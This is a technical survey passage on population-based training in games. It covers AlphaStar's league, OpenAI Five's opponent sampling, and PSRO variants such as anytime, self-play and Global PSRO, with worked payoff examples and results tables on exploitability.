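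StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. AlphaStar had about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of actions. Strategies beat one another in cycles, so plain self-play is risky.

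### Starting from human games

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The human games mattered because good strategies are hard to find by chance. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will use air units badly at first and lose more often, so it will probably give them up before learning to use them well. This is how a response oracle can miss a profitable deviation.

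Vinyals and colleagues used the human data in three ways during reinforcement learning. Every agent started from the imitation network and was penalized when its action probabilities moved away from that network's. The main agents also received extra reward in some games for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order of its first 20 buildings and units. These additions help exploration, but because the agents no longer train purely to win, even perfect training would not produce an exact best response.

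### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play draws opponents equally often from all past policies. In a long run, the agent already beats most of them nearly every time and learns little from doing it again. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) chooses opponents by how well the agent does against them. If $A$ is the agent and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of stored players, it meets player $B$ with probability

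$$\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

AlphaStar used two versions of $f$. The default, $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, favours the opponents that beat the agent most often, and a larger $p$ makes the preference stronger. The alternative, $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. It suits agents that are struggling, because an agent that loses every game has nothing to learn from. With four stored players and $p = 2$, the probabilities might be:

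| Agent's win rate against the player | Equal weights | $f_{\text{hard}}$ | $f_{\text{var}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 70% | 25% | 9% | 31% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 37% |
| 20% | 25% | 65% | 24% |

The difference is greatest when one rare strategy beats the agent. Suppose the agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 stored players and 10% against one more. Its average win rate across the 100 players is 94%. It would meet the last player in 1% of its games with equal weights, but in 77% with $f_{\text{hard}}$ and $p = 2$.

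Vinyals and colleagues describe $f_{\text{hard}}$ as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst-case win rate, but the approximation can be rough. Suppose that in a version of rock-paper-scissors, rock always beats scissors, but paper beats rock, and scissors beats paper, only 75% of the time. The equilibrium is rock 1/4, paper 1/2, scissors 1/4. An agent playing this mixture wins half its games against each action, so if the league stores one player for each action, the agent would meet all three equally often. But rock wins 58% of games against an equal mixture, so training would push the agent away from equilibrium and towards rock.

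With $p = 2$, the agent and its opponents are in balance only when the agent plays rock 42% of the time, paper 50% and scissors 8%. A player who always chose paper would beat it in 59% of games. With $p = 10$, the win rate falls to 52%. PFSP does not lead to an equilibrium by itself, though AlphaStar's league behaved in a more complicated way because it kept adding players.

### Main agents and exploiters

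The league trained twelve agents, which differed mainly in the opponents they played. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent player.

| Agent | Opponents | When it adds a copy | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (one per race) | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all stored players; 15% PFSP against old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
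| Main exploiter (one per race) | The current main agents, or older copies of them if it wins less than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
| League exploiter (two per race) | PFSP against all stored players | When it beats every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

A main exploiter only needs to beat the current main agent, so an early surprise attack is enough even if it beats no other player. A copy of the exploiter is then stored, and the main agent has to learn a defence against it. After a reset, the exploiter starts again from human play and may find a different attack. League exploiters look for strategies that no stored player can handle.

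The exploiters' strategies turned out to be specialised. In DeepMind's copy of the paper, Vinyals and colleagues count the three-player cycles across the whole league in which each player beats the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

Training took 44 days. Each of the twelve agents used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips and played 16,000 games at a time. By the end, the league had almost 900 stored players.

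### Results on the public ladder

AlphaStar then played on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, under anonymous accounts. It had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. The imitation network alone was rated above 84% of human players. The final main agents were rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. They won 61 of their 90 final games.

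### Comparisons with simpler training

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the method in shorter runs on one map, with Protoss on both sides. In the first comparison, they used only main agents and varied how these agents chose opponents. They measured strength by Elo rating against a fixed set of test players, and forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over the run.

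| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced much stronger agents than fictitious self-play, but these agents lost more often than they won against at least one of their own past versions. Mixing self-play with PFSP removed this forgetting but added only 21 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52%. The runs stopped at $10^{10}$ steps, so they show how fast each method learns, not how strong its agents would eventually become. Fictitious self-play may look especially bad in a short run because it spends many games on weak opponents.

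Exploiters helped more. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A second measure, which compares whole leagues when each side mixes its players as well as possible, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. Some of this gain may come from familiarity with the type of opponent, because the test players included 20 early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run.

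Human data made the largest difference. Without it, agents reached an Elo of 149, well below the game's strongest built-in bot at 603. The imitation network reached 936 with no reinforcement learning. Further training raised this to 1,020, adding a penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and giving agents human strategies to follow raised it to 1,540. AlphaStar's success is therefore evidence for league training combined with a large store of human games, and provides little evidence of what a league could do from scratch.

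### Which parts have a convergence proof

Most of the league's structure comes from fictitious self-play and PSRO. Agents train against stored policies, each opponent stays fixed for a whole game, and a central program keeps a table of estimated win rates. Bighashdel and colleagues count AlphaStar among the methods inspired by PSRO, along with a program for Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the board game.

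The convergence proofs don't carry over, for several reasons:

- PSRO's proof for a Nash meta-solver needs the agents to train against an equilibrium of the payoff table, and fictitious play needs an average of past best responses. PFSP uses neither. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) explains the difference as one of aims: a league's main agent tries to beat everyone in the population, not just the policies that game theory selects.
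- The main agents never stop to compute a response to a fixed mixture. They keep learning while the mixture changes.
- AlphaStar plays its latest main agent. In fictitious play and double oracle, the guarantee is for a mixture of stored policies.

Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium of the league's payoff table as training went on. It put most of its weight on recent players, which suggests that the main agents were not cycling through the same strategies. But it is an equilibrium only among the strategies the league had found.

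### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five relied much less on its past versions. It played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, using only 17 of the game's 117 characters. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it without human games. The network played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it would not forget how to beat them.

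Each of the $N$ stored versions has a score $q_i$, and the network meets version $i$ with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. If the stored version wins, its score stays the same. If the current network wins, the score changes to

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}, \qquad \eta = 0.01.$$

New versions join with the highest score so far. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for the fact that the network plays some versions more often than others. If the network beats version $i$ with probability $w_i$, that version's score falls by an average of $\eta w_i / N$ per game against old versions, however rarely that version is chosen. Suppose there are 100 stored versions, and two start with equal scores. The network always beats one and beats the other half the time. After 100,000 games against old versions, their scores differ by about 5, so the network plays the harder opponent about 150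 times as often.

This is in effect the multiplicative-weights rule, used to pick whichever old version does best against the current network. When both players use that rule, their average strategies approach equilibrium. This guarantee doesn't apply to OpenAI Five because its network plays most of its games against itself and doesn't follow a low-regret rule, and because OpenAI used the latest policy instead of an average. Berner and colleagues call the method similar in spirit to fictitious play but point out this last difference.

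Training lasted ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day). In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public over four days, including 3,140 games that the opponents abandoned. Berner and colleagues did not run full comparisons for many design choices, so it is unclear how much the old versions contributed.

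Other large systems trained without a population. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites JueWu, which plays the team game Honor of Kings, and the Mahjong program Suphx as examples. More recent agents for Stratego and Generals.io also trained without one.

### Making the exploiters stronger

Reproducing a league takes a lot of computation, and the exploiters are the first agents to weaken when computation is short. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), an open-source StarCraft II project, a full training period for an exploiter would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the problem grew worse as training went on.

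Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, similarly found that the exploiters in their reimplementation of AlphaStar mostly stopped finding weaknesses in the main agent late in training. Vinyals and colleagues had taken the declining results of their main exploiters as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang and colleagues' result suggests another explanation, that the exploiters could no longer search well enough. The two explanations are difficult to tell apart because a failed attack is weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit.

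Their system, ROA-Star, gives some exploiters a particular human strategy to pursue until the next reset. One type of exploiter starts from the current main agent and refines a strategy that already works well for that agent. Another starts from the imitation network and learns strategies that the main agent cannot yet carry out well. ROA-Star also predicts what the opponent is building out of sight, and rewards agents for scouting that improves the prediction.

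Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their version of AlphaStar for ten days on the same hardware. They then had each final main agent play 100 games against every player from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar reimplementation | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against the worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

Assuming no draws, an opponent that wins 99% of games shows that the reimplementation's exploitability is about 0.98 or more, out of a maximum of 1. The same calculation gives about 0.12 for ROA-Star, but that figure could be mostly noise, because a win rate measured over 100 games is typically off by about 5 percentage points and ROA-Star's 44% is the lowest of many such measurements. A better-trained opponent might also beat ROA-Star far more often. Neither figure applies to DeepMind's AlphaStar, which trained for longer and with more hardware.

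After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three leading professionals, winning 12 against one and 10 against each of the others. The professionals could use any strategy. ROA-Star led all three early on, but its lead shrank or disappeared as they learned how it played. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. But a 10–10 result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and the tests covered only one map and one race.

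The paper says the training used orders of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar's. Its figures for each agent suggest a smaller reduction: 2,400 simultaneous games, compared with 16,000 for AlphaStar, and 11,000 training steps per second, compared with 50,000.

### Stored opponents in 2026

Many smaller projects now use stored opponents, usually with simple rules for choosing them. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner races one of its own past versions 75% of the time, from a store that grows to about 55. Otherwise it races one of 20 fixed policies, including four that trained only for fast laps and ignore other racers. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) adds a policy to the pool when its Elo rating exceeds the current best by 10 points, in a run of 12,000 episodes. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem*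 (2026) trains against a league, a set of deliberately flawed players and a buffer of its own past versions, because it is meant to exploit weak play as well as be hard to beat.

Robotics researchers use the same ideas. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends PFSP because, as Vinyals and colleagues argued, sampling opponents equally wastes games on those that are too weak or too strong. *AgilePE* (2026) compares three ways of choosing opponents, with the same amount of training for each, for a drone that chases another and tries to keep it in view. A pursuer and an evader from the study also ran on two real drones without retraining.

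*RoboStriker* (2026) stays closest to the original theory. It uses neural fictitious self-play to train humanoid robots to box. The agents choose among movements they have already learned, because fictitious self-play on raw motor commands often fails when the robots fall over. *RoboStriker* reports that its method consistently beat the others in an eight-by-eight tournament between training methods. By contrast, *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) draws mainly on recent opponents and states that it does not implement exact fictitious play.

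These are all research demonstrations. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did face the public, but in limited trials and not as lasting products.

Training against stored opponents doesn't always help. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares it with plain self-play in a card game. Against the strongest scripted opponent, agents that trained against their latest version won 43.5% of games, and agents that trained against past versions won 40.6%. The paper attributes the difference to agents learning less per game from old opponents, and suggests that the extra variety might help in a longer run. In AlphaStar's short runs, self-play also reached a much higher Elo than fictitious self-play.

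### Match results and distance from equilibrium

In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhang, Xu and colleagues classify Elo and similar ratings as measures of relative skill, not of distance from equilibrium. An agent can have a high rating even if one opponent beats it reliably.

*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) describes a league for a card game, with 1.25 million games per training run. How well a training recipe ranked depended heavily on the opponents used for testing. One recipe gave the best results against outside opponents, winning 97.3% of games against a rule-based player, compared with 93.2% for another recipe. But when 20 trained agents played one another, agents from the first recipe had an average rank of 17.7, and those from the second averaged 5.4.

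Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's ladder games do not directly measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. Its opponents didn't know whom they were playing and couldn't practise against it. Still, Huang and colleagues point to published replays in which a few Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive towers built near the opponent's base.

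OpenAI Five's public games were a better test, because Berner and colleagues invited people to look for ways to beat it. Only 29 of 3,193 teams did, winning 42 games in total. But the average win rate over thousands of teams would hardly change if one team found a reliable way to win.

The clearest evidence came from a second agent that Berner and colleagues at OpenAI trained from scratch after the matches, using the final version of the game and training code and about a fifth of the original's computation. It won over 98% of its games against the program that had beaten the world champions, although it had not trained to beat that program. If it won that often from both sides of the map, the original's exploitability was at least 0.96 out of 1.

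## Choosing which mixture to train against, 2019 to 2026

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five chose opponents by simple rules, such as favouring the old versions that beat the agent most often. In PSRO, the meta-solver makes this choice. Each new policy requires a full training run, so a poor mixture can waste a lot of computation.

### Ratings and cycles in one payoff table

Balduzzi and colleagues started from their split of a game into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Suppose that three policies A, B and C earn these payoffs against one another, with the row player's payoff shown:

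| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| **B** | −4 | 0 | 4 |
| **C** | 1 | −4 | 0 |

A policy's rating is the average of its row, which gives A a rating of 1, B 0 and C −1. The transitive part of the table consists of the differences between ratings. The rest is the cyclic part, in which every row adds up to zero:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-1\\-4&0&4\\1&-4&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\-1&0&1\\-2&-1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3&-3\\-3&0&3\\3&-3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

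A has the highest rating but loses to C, which has the lowest. The equilibrium gives A and C a weight of 4/9 each and B only 1/9, so a method that trained mainly against highly rated policies would neglect C. The ratings also depend on which policies are in the table. Adding a second copy of B would raise A's rating from 1 to 7/4, even though every policy would play as before.

### Rectified Nash responses

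Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a population that covers all the effective styles of play in a game, rather than only an equilibrium. They represented a population by its gamescape, the set of all payoff rows that a player can produce by mixing the stored policies.

Their algorithm, rectified Nash response, first finds an equilibrium of the restricted game. For each policy with positive weight in that equilibrium, it then trains a successor only against the opponents that the policy already beats or ties, in proportion to their equilibrium weights. In the table above, A's successor would train against A and B but not C.

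Rectified Nash response ignores a policy's weaknesses because fixing them can just duplicate a policy the population already has. Training rock to beat paper turns it into scissors, while training it against scissors can produce a better version of rock. In one test game, each policy is a point in a disc. Three points spaced evenly around the centre beat one another in a cycle, and points nearer the edge win and lose by more. The centre ties with everything, so it is an equilibrium. Double oracle stops once its policies surround the centre, whereas rectified Nash response keeps pushing them towards the edge. The extra spread doesn't make the population any harder to exploit, but it helps the population win more against a weak opponent.

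Rectified Nash response was tested on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and tries to win the most areas, and on a similar continuous game. With the same number of calls to the response oracle, it produced stronger populations than self-play, equal weights or double oracle. In each comparison, both populations played their optimal mixtures against each other, so the results measured relative strength, not exploitability.

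Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that rectified Nash response can also stop without finding an equilibrium. An example is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that beats each of the others by 1/4, starting from a population of only the original three. Rock's successor trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 1/2 against that mixture and the fourth action earns only 1/4, so training returns rock again. The same happens with paper and scissors, so the algorithm never finds the fourth action. Double oracle would find it, because it responds to an equal mixture of all three, against which the fourth action earns 1/4 and the others earn 0.

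### Spinning tops

How many different opponents an agent needs may depend on how good it already is. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) suggested that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is the strength of policies and width is the amount of cycling among policies of that strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where policies lose to almost everything, widest at middling skill, and narrow again near the best play.

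"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proved that games like Go contain extremely long cycles, in which each policy beats the next and the last beats the first. If each player can send $n$ bits of information through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible, then any table of wins and losses between $2^n$ policies can occur in the game. Each policy uses its opening moves to send its own number and reads the opponent's number from theirs. Both then look up who should win and play to produce that result. In Go, the players can exchange at least 1,000 bits, so the game has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ policies. Even tic-tac-toe allows about 5.6 bits, enough for any table of 47 policies.

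No serious player would use these policies, because they often lose on purpose. The theorem therefore shows that long cycles exist among weak policies, but it does not show that cycles become rarer among the strongest ones.

The evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments on nine games. For most of them, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents per game from search programs of different strengths, including some designed to lose. They found an equilibrium among the agents, set aside the agents played in it as the first cluster, and repeated this with the rest. The size of a cluster measures the width of the spinning top at that level of strength. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board, the clusters were largest at middling strength. Czarnecki and colleagues found the same shape among the agents in AlphaStar's league. But in Blotto, the clusters kept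 growing with strength.

The way Czarnecki and colleagues chose the agents may account for some of the shape. A sample with many agents of middling strength will tend to have large clusters at that level, and they acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee an even sample.

The clusters help explain why training against a population works. If a population contains a whole cluster, any policy that beats every member must come from a higher cluster, because the cluster's equilibrium mixture at least breaks even against every policy in its own and lower clusters.

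Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how large a population needs to be. They started with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest agent with the weakest available one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, which differed between games, nearly all runs reached the strongest agents. In the disc game, no population was large enough. If the hypothesis is right, an agent that first learns from human games, as AlphaStar did, may start above the widest part of the spinning top and need fewer kinds of opponent.

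### Rewarding diversity

Several later versions of PSRO give a new policy a bonus during training for differing from the stored ones. Yao and colleagues review these methods and find that most measure difference by payoffs. Two of these measures are meant to enlarge the gamescape. One is the distance between the new policy's payoff row and the nearest row that a mixture of stored policies could produce. The other treats the payoff rows as vectors and favours populations whose vectors point in many directions.

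Yao and colleagues prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability, the exploitability of the population's best mixture. To see why, suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors have stored only rock and may also forfeit, which costs 5.

| New policy | Distance from the stored payoffs | Population exploitability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeit | 5 | 1 |
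| Paper | 1 | 1/3 |
| Equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors | 0 | 0 |

The distances rank the three policies in reverse order of usefulness. Forfeiting is useless but adds the most variety. The equal mixture solves the game but adds nothing to the gamescape, because it earns 0 against rock, just as rock does. The training objective also rewards winning, so forfeiting would score higher than paper only if the bonus were more than 1.5 times the distance.

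Their own method, Policy Space Diversity PSRO, compares what policies do instead of what they earn. It trains the new policy to maximise

$$u(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda \min_{\pi' \in H} \mathrm{dist}(\pi, \pi'),$$

where $\sigma$ is the opponent's equilibrium mixture in the restricted game, $H$ is the set of all mixtures of the player's stored policies, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. To compute the distance, they represent each policy by the probabilities with which it chooses each sequence of its own actions, and estimate the difference from sampled play. By this measure, the equal mixture does differ from rock.

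Their main theoretical result is that enlarging $H$ never raises population exploitability. They also prove that if the method converges, it has found an equilibrium of the full game. But adding any new policy, even one that always forfeits, enlarges $H$, so the first result gives no reason to expect that the more distant of two candidates will lower exploitability more.

Yao and colleagues report that their method produced much less exploitable policies than earlier versions of PSRO. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Global PSRO, later got mixed results when they tested the diversity bonus with four meta-solvers on 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. After 19 million steps of play, population exploitability was higher with the bonus for all four meta-solvers. After 154 million steps, it was lower for three of them. With equal weights, for example, it was 0.149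 with the bonus and 0.230 without.

### When exploitability rises after a policy is added

Adding policies to a population never makes its best mixture more exploitable. Double oracle may not choose that mixture, because it considers only the opponent's stored policies. McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that the exploitability of the mixture it chooses can therefore rise from one round to the next.

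A game with three policies illustrates this. The second policy beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. Both players start with the first policy.

| Both populations | Double oracle's mixture | Exploitability | Least exploitable mixture | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 1 | First | 1 |
| First, second | Second | 2 | First 2/3, second 1/3 | 2/3 |
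| All three | Third | 0 | Third | 0 |

In the second round, double oracle puts all its weight on the second policy because it beats the first, and doesn't account for the third, which isn't in the population yet. McAleer and colleagues extended the example to nine policies, and exploitability rose in every round except the last. This matters in large games, where researchers nearly always stop PSRO long before it converges.

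The bounds from each round of double oracle make it possible to keep the best mixture found so far. But the algorithm would still train new policies against the worse mixtures, and when the responses are learned, nobody knows for certain which mixture was best.

### Anytime double oracle

McAleer and colleagues' solution, anytime double oracle, has each player choose the mixture of their stored policies that is least exploitable by an opponent who may use any policy in the game. Each player then adds a best response to the other's mixture.

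The proof that exploitability never rises takes only a few lines. Let $X_t$ and $Y_t$ be the populations in round $t$. The first player's mixture guarantees

$$a_t = \max_{x \in \Delta(X_t)} \min_y u(x,y),$$

where $\Delta(X_t)$ is the set of mixtures of the policies in $X_t$ and $y$ ranges over all policies. Every mixture of $X_t$ is also a mixture of the larger population $X_{t+1}$. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so $a_{t+1} \ge a_t$. By the same argument, the most that the first player can earn against the second player's mixture,

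$$b_t = \min_{y \in \Delta(Y_t)} \max_x u(x,y),$$

never rises. The duality gap is $b_t - a_t$, so it never rises either.

The algorithm stops when every best response to either mixture is already in a population. The opponent then gains nothing from using policies outside their population, so both $a_t$ and $b_t$ equal the value of the ordinary restricted game, and the gap is zero.

Anytime double oracle must choose a new best response whenever one exists, or it can get stuck. In the three-policy example, the second and third policies both earn 2/3 against the mixture in the second round. The second is already stored, so the algorithm would be stuck if the oracle returned it. McAleer and colleagues warn that choosing a new best response could be difficult with reinforcement learning and suggest a diversity bonus as a possible remedy.

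Even with this guarantee, exploitability may stay the same for many rounds, and in the worst case the algorithm still adds every policy.

### Anytime PSRO

Finding the least exploitable mixture requires solving a game against an opponent with no restrictions, which is impractical in a large game. Anytime PSRO approximates the solution while it trains the next response. For each player, it runs two processes together:

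- The opponent's response network trains against the player's current mixture.
- A low-regret rule, such as multiplicative weights, shifts the player's mixture towards the stored policies that do best against that network.

The mixture adapts to whatever weakness the network finds. At the end of the round, the network joins the opponent's population. The method uses as many training games as PSRO.

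If the responses were exact and each player's mixture came within $\varepsilon$ of the best guarantee available, exploitability could rise by at most $\varepsilon$ per round. This bound is not guaranteed when the responses are partly trained networks, because the mixture may protect against an attack that is not the strongest one.

In the experiments, anytime PSRO was generally steadier than PSRO. In a continuous game, PSRO needed about five million training games to return to the exploitability of its random starting policy, while anytime PSRO's exploitability stayed below PSRO's throughout. Anytime PSRO also did better in 13-card Goofspiel. In Leduc poker with deep networks, the two reached similar exploitability, though anytime PSRO's curve was smoother. With tables instead of networks, anytime PSRO did better than PSRO in Leduc, but both remained far more exploitable than counterfactual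 regret minimisation would be.

Zhang and colleagues' later Goofspiel tests suggest that anytime PSRO's advantage comes mainly early in training. After 38 million steps, population exploitability was 0.223 for anytime PSRO and 0.411 for PSRO with a Nash meta-solver. After 154 million steps, the figures were 0.191 and 0.193.

### Self-play PSRO

Anytime PSRO still adds only best responses, which are usually deterministic, so it may need many of them to represent a mixed equilibrium. For example, a game could have seven actions in a ring, each beating one neighbour, losing to the other and tying with the rest. The only equilibrium gives all seven equal probability, so the population needs all seven. Adding the equal mixture as a single policy would solve the game immediately.

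*Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument with a ring of six actions, but it doesn't quite hold there. Playing every second action with probability 1/3 each is also an equilibrium, so three actions are enough.

Self-play PSRO is designed to add a useful mixed policy to the population in each round. It extends anytime PSRO by training an extra policy for each player against the opponent's current response network. The extra policy changes as that network changes. At the end of the round, the algorithm adds the average of all the extra policy's versions to the population, along with the usual best response. Training the extra policy takes more computation but no more games, because it learns from games that the other networks have already played.

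McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, compared the three methods. In Leduc poker, a small version of Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors, self-play PSRO had much lower exploitability from the first round. It also learned faster with deep networks in Liar's Dice, Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors. After five training rounds on repeated rock-paper-scissors, the averaged policies had much more weight in the final mixture than the best responses, so they evidently contributed to the improvement.

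Self-play PSRO's advantage may not last, because it tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO and can even get slightly worse. McAleer and colleagues explain that a low-regret rule has more trouble finding good weights when one of the policies is still changing. They suggest switching to anytime PSRO after some rounds, but have no principled way to decide when.

### A limit on meta-solvers that see only the restricted game

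Most meta-solvers, including equal weights, Nash equilibrium, α-rank and projected replicator dynamics, compute their mixture from the restricted game's payoff table alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any such meta-solver and any number $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all $N$. The theorem assumes exact best responses, so better training wouldn't avoid these cases.

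The proof constructs the game step by step in response to the rule's choices. Whenever the rule produces a mixture, the proof adds a policy that beats every earlier policy and is the best response to this mixture but not to any earlier one. The last policy beats all the others and is an equilibrium by itself, but PSRO cannot reach it early because some weaker policy always earns more against the current mixture. If the rule instead keeps producing mixtures whose best responses are already stored, PSRO never reaches it. The bigger-number game, double oracle's worst case, has the same structure.

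Each bad game is specific to one rule. Zhang and colleagues show that when the equilibrium mixes an odd number $S$ of policies, a rule's bad games include some that another rule would solve in at most $S+2$ rounds. But finding that other rule requires knowing the payoffs of the full game.

### Global PSRO

Global PSRO trains several responses per round and keeps the one that most reduces population exploitability. One response is trained against a mixture from an ordinary meta-solver, and the others are trained against random mixtures of the stored policies. A single network, which takes the mixture as an input, learns all the responses. The algorithm compares them using the same kind of procedure as anytime PSRO. It also adds the policy it found that best exploits the enlarged population.

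The random mixtures help because they can reveal policies that the ordinary rule would reach only after many rounds. For some of the bad games, Zhang and colleagues bound the expected number of added policies by

$$2 + \frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}},$$

where $K$ is the number of mixtures tried per round and $c$ depends on the game. With $S = 1$, the bound approaches 4 as $K$ grows. But if $c = 0.01$ and $K = 10$, it is about 25, and nothing prevents $c$ from being much smaller.

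They ran all methods with the same number of steps of play, including the steps that Global PSRO spent on rejected candidates. These are the estimates of population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs:

| Method | 19 million steps | 77 million steps | 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
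| PSRO, Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO, α-rank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Shared network, α-rank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

The shared-network method, which stores the whole population in one network, was a check on whether Global PSRO's advantage comes only from sharing a network. It learned fastest at first but ended with almost three times Global PSRO's population exploitability.

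Global PSRO also did best in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO with a Nash meta-solver was sometimes slightly better, probably because the restricted game soon resembles the full game. Choosing among the candidates at random, or training only against the ordinary meta-solver's mixture, removed most of the benefit.

The Goofspiel figures come from attackers trained with the same general method as Global PSRO's selection step, but with more training, so the attackers may miss the same weaknesses. The smaller games provide a check because Zhang and colleagues could compute population exploitability exactly in them. Selecting policies with the exact values improved the results only modestly in those games.

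### Meta-solvers found by a language model

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) automated the search for a better rule. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves a program by having a language model repeatedly rewrite it and keeping the best-scoring versions. Starting from equal weights, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the code that chooses the training mixture and the code that chooses the final one. The score was exploitability in four small games.

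The winning program, SHOR-PSRO, combines a form of regret matching with a preference for the best single policy, and changes the balance between them over time. Li and colleagues then removed one part at a time. Without regret matching, exploitability in the 14 games held back for testing was typically about 19 times as high. Removing either the preference for the best single policy or the changes over time slightly improved the test results, so the search had evidently fitted these parts to its four training games.

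They therefore wrote a simpler rule, PM-PSRO. It simulates repeated play of the restricted game and gives policy $k$ a weight proportional to

$$\max\Big(0, \sum_t \big(u_k^t - \bar u^t\big)\Big),$$

where $u_k^t$ is what the policy would earn in step $t$ and $\bar u^t$ is the plain average over the player's stored policies. Ordinary regret matching would subtract what the current mixture earns instead. The rule returns the average of the weights over all steps, and takes more steps as the population grows. In the test games, its exploitability was typically about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's.

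In a comparison with five standard meta-solvers, both new rules ranked in the top three across all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability in 12. The comparison did not include anytime PSRO or Global PSRO.

All these tests used exact payoffs and exact best responses, in games with fewer than 350,000 information states. The best responses split probability equally among tied actions, so they could be mixed policies, which a trained network's responses often are not. It is therefore unclear whether the ranking would hold with learned responses. The results come from a single run of the search, and neither rule has a convergence proof. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also applies to PM-PSRO, because it uses only the restricted game's payoffs. In some games, PM-PSRO would therefore have to add every policy or would never reach an equilibrium.

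## Making each best response cheaper, 2020 to 2026

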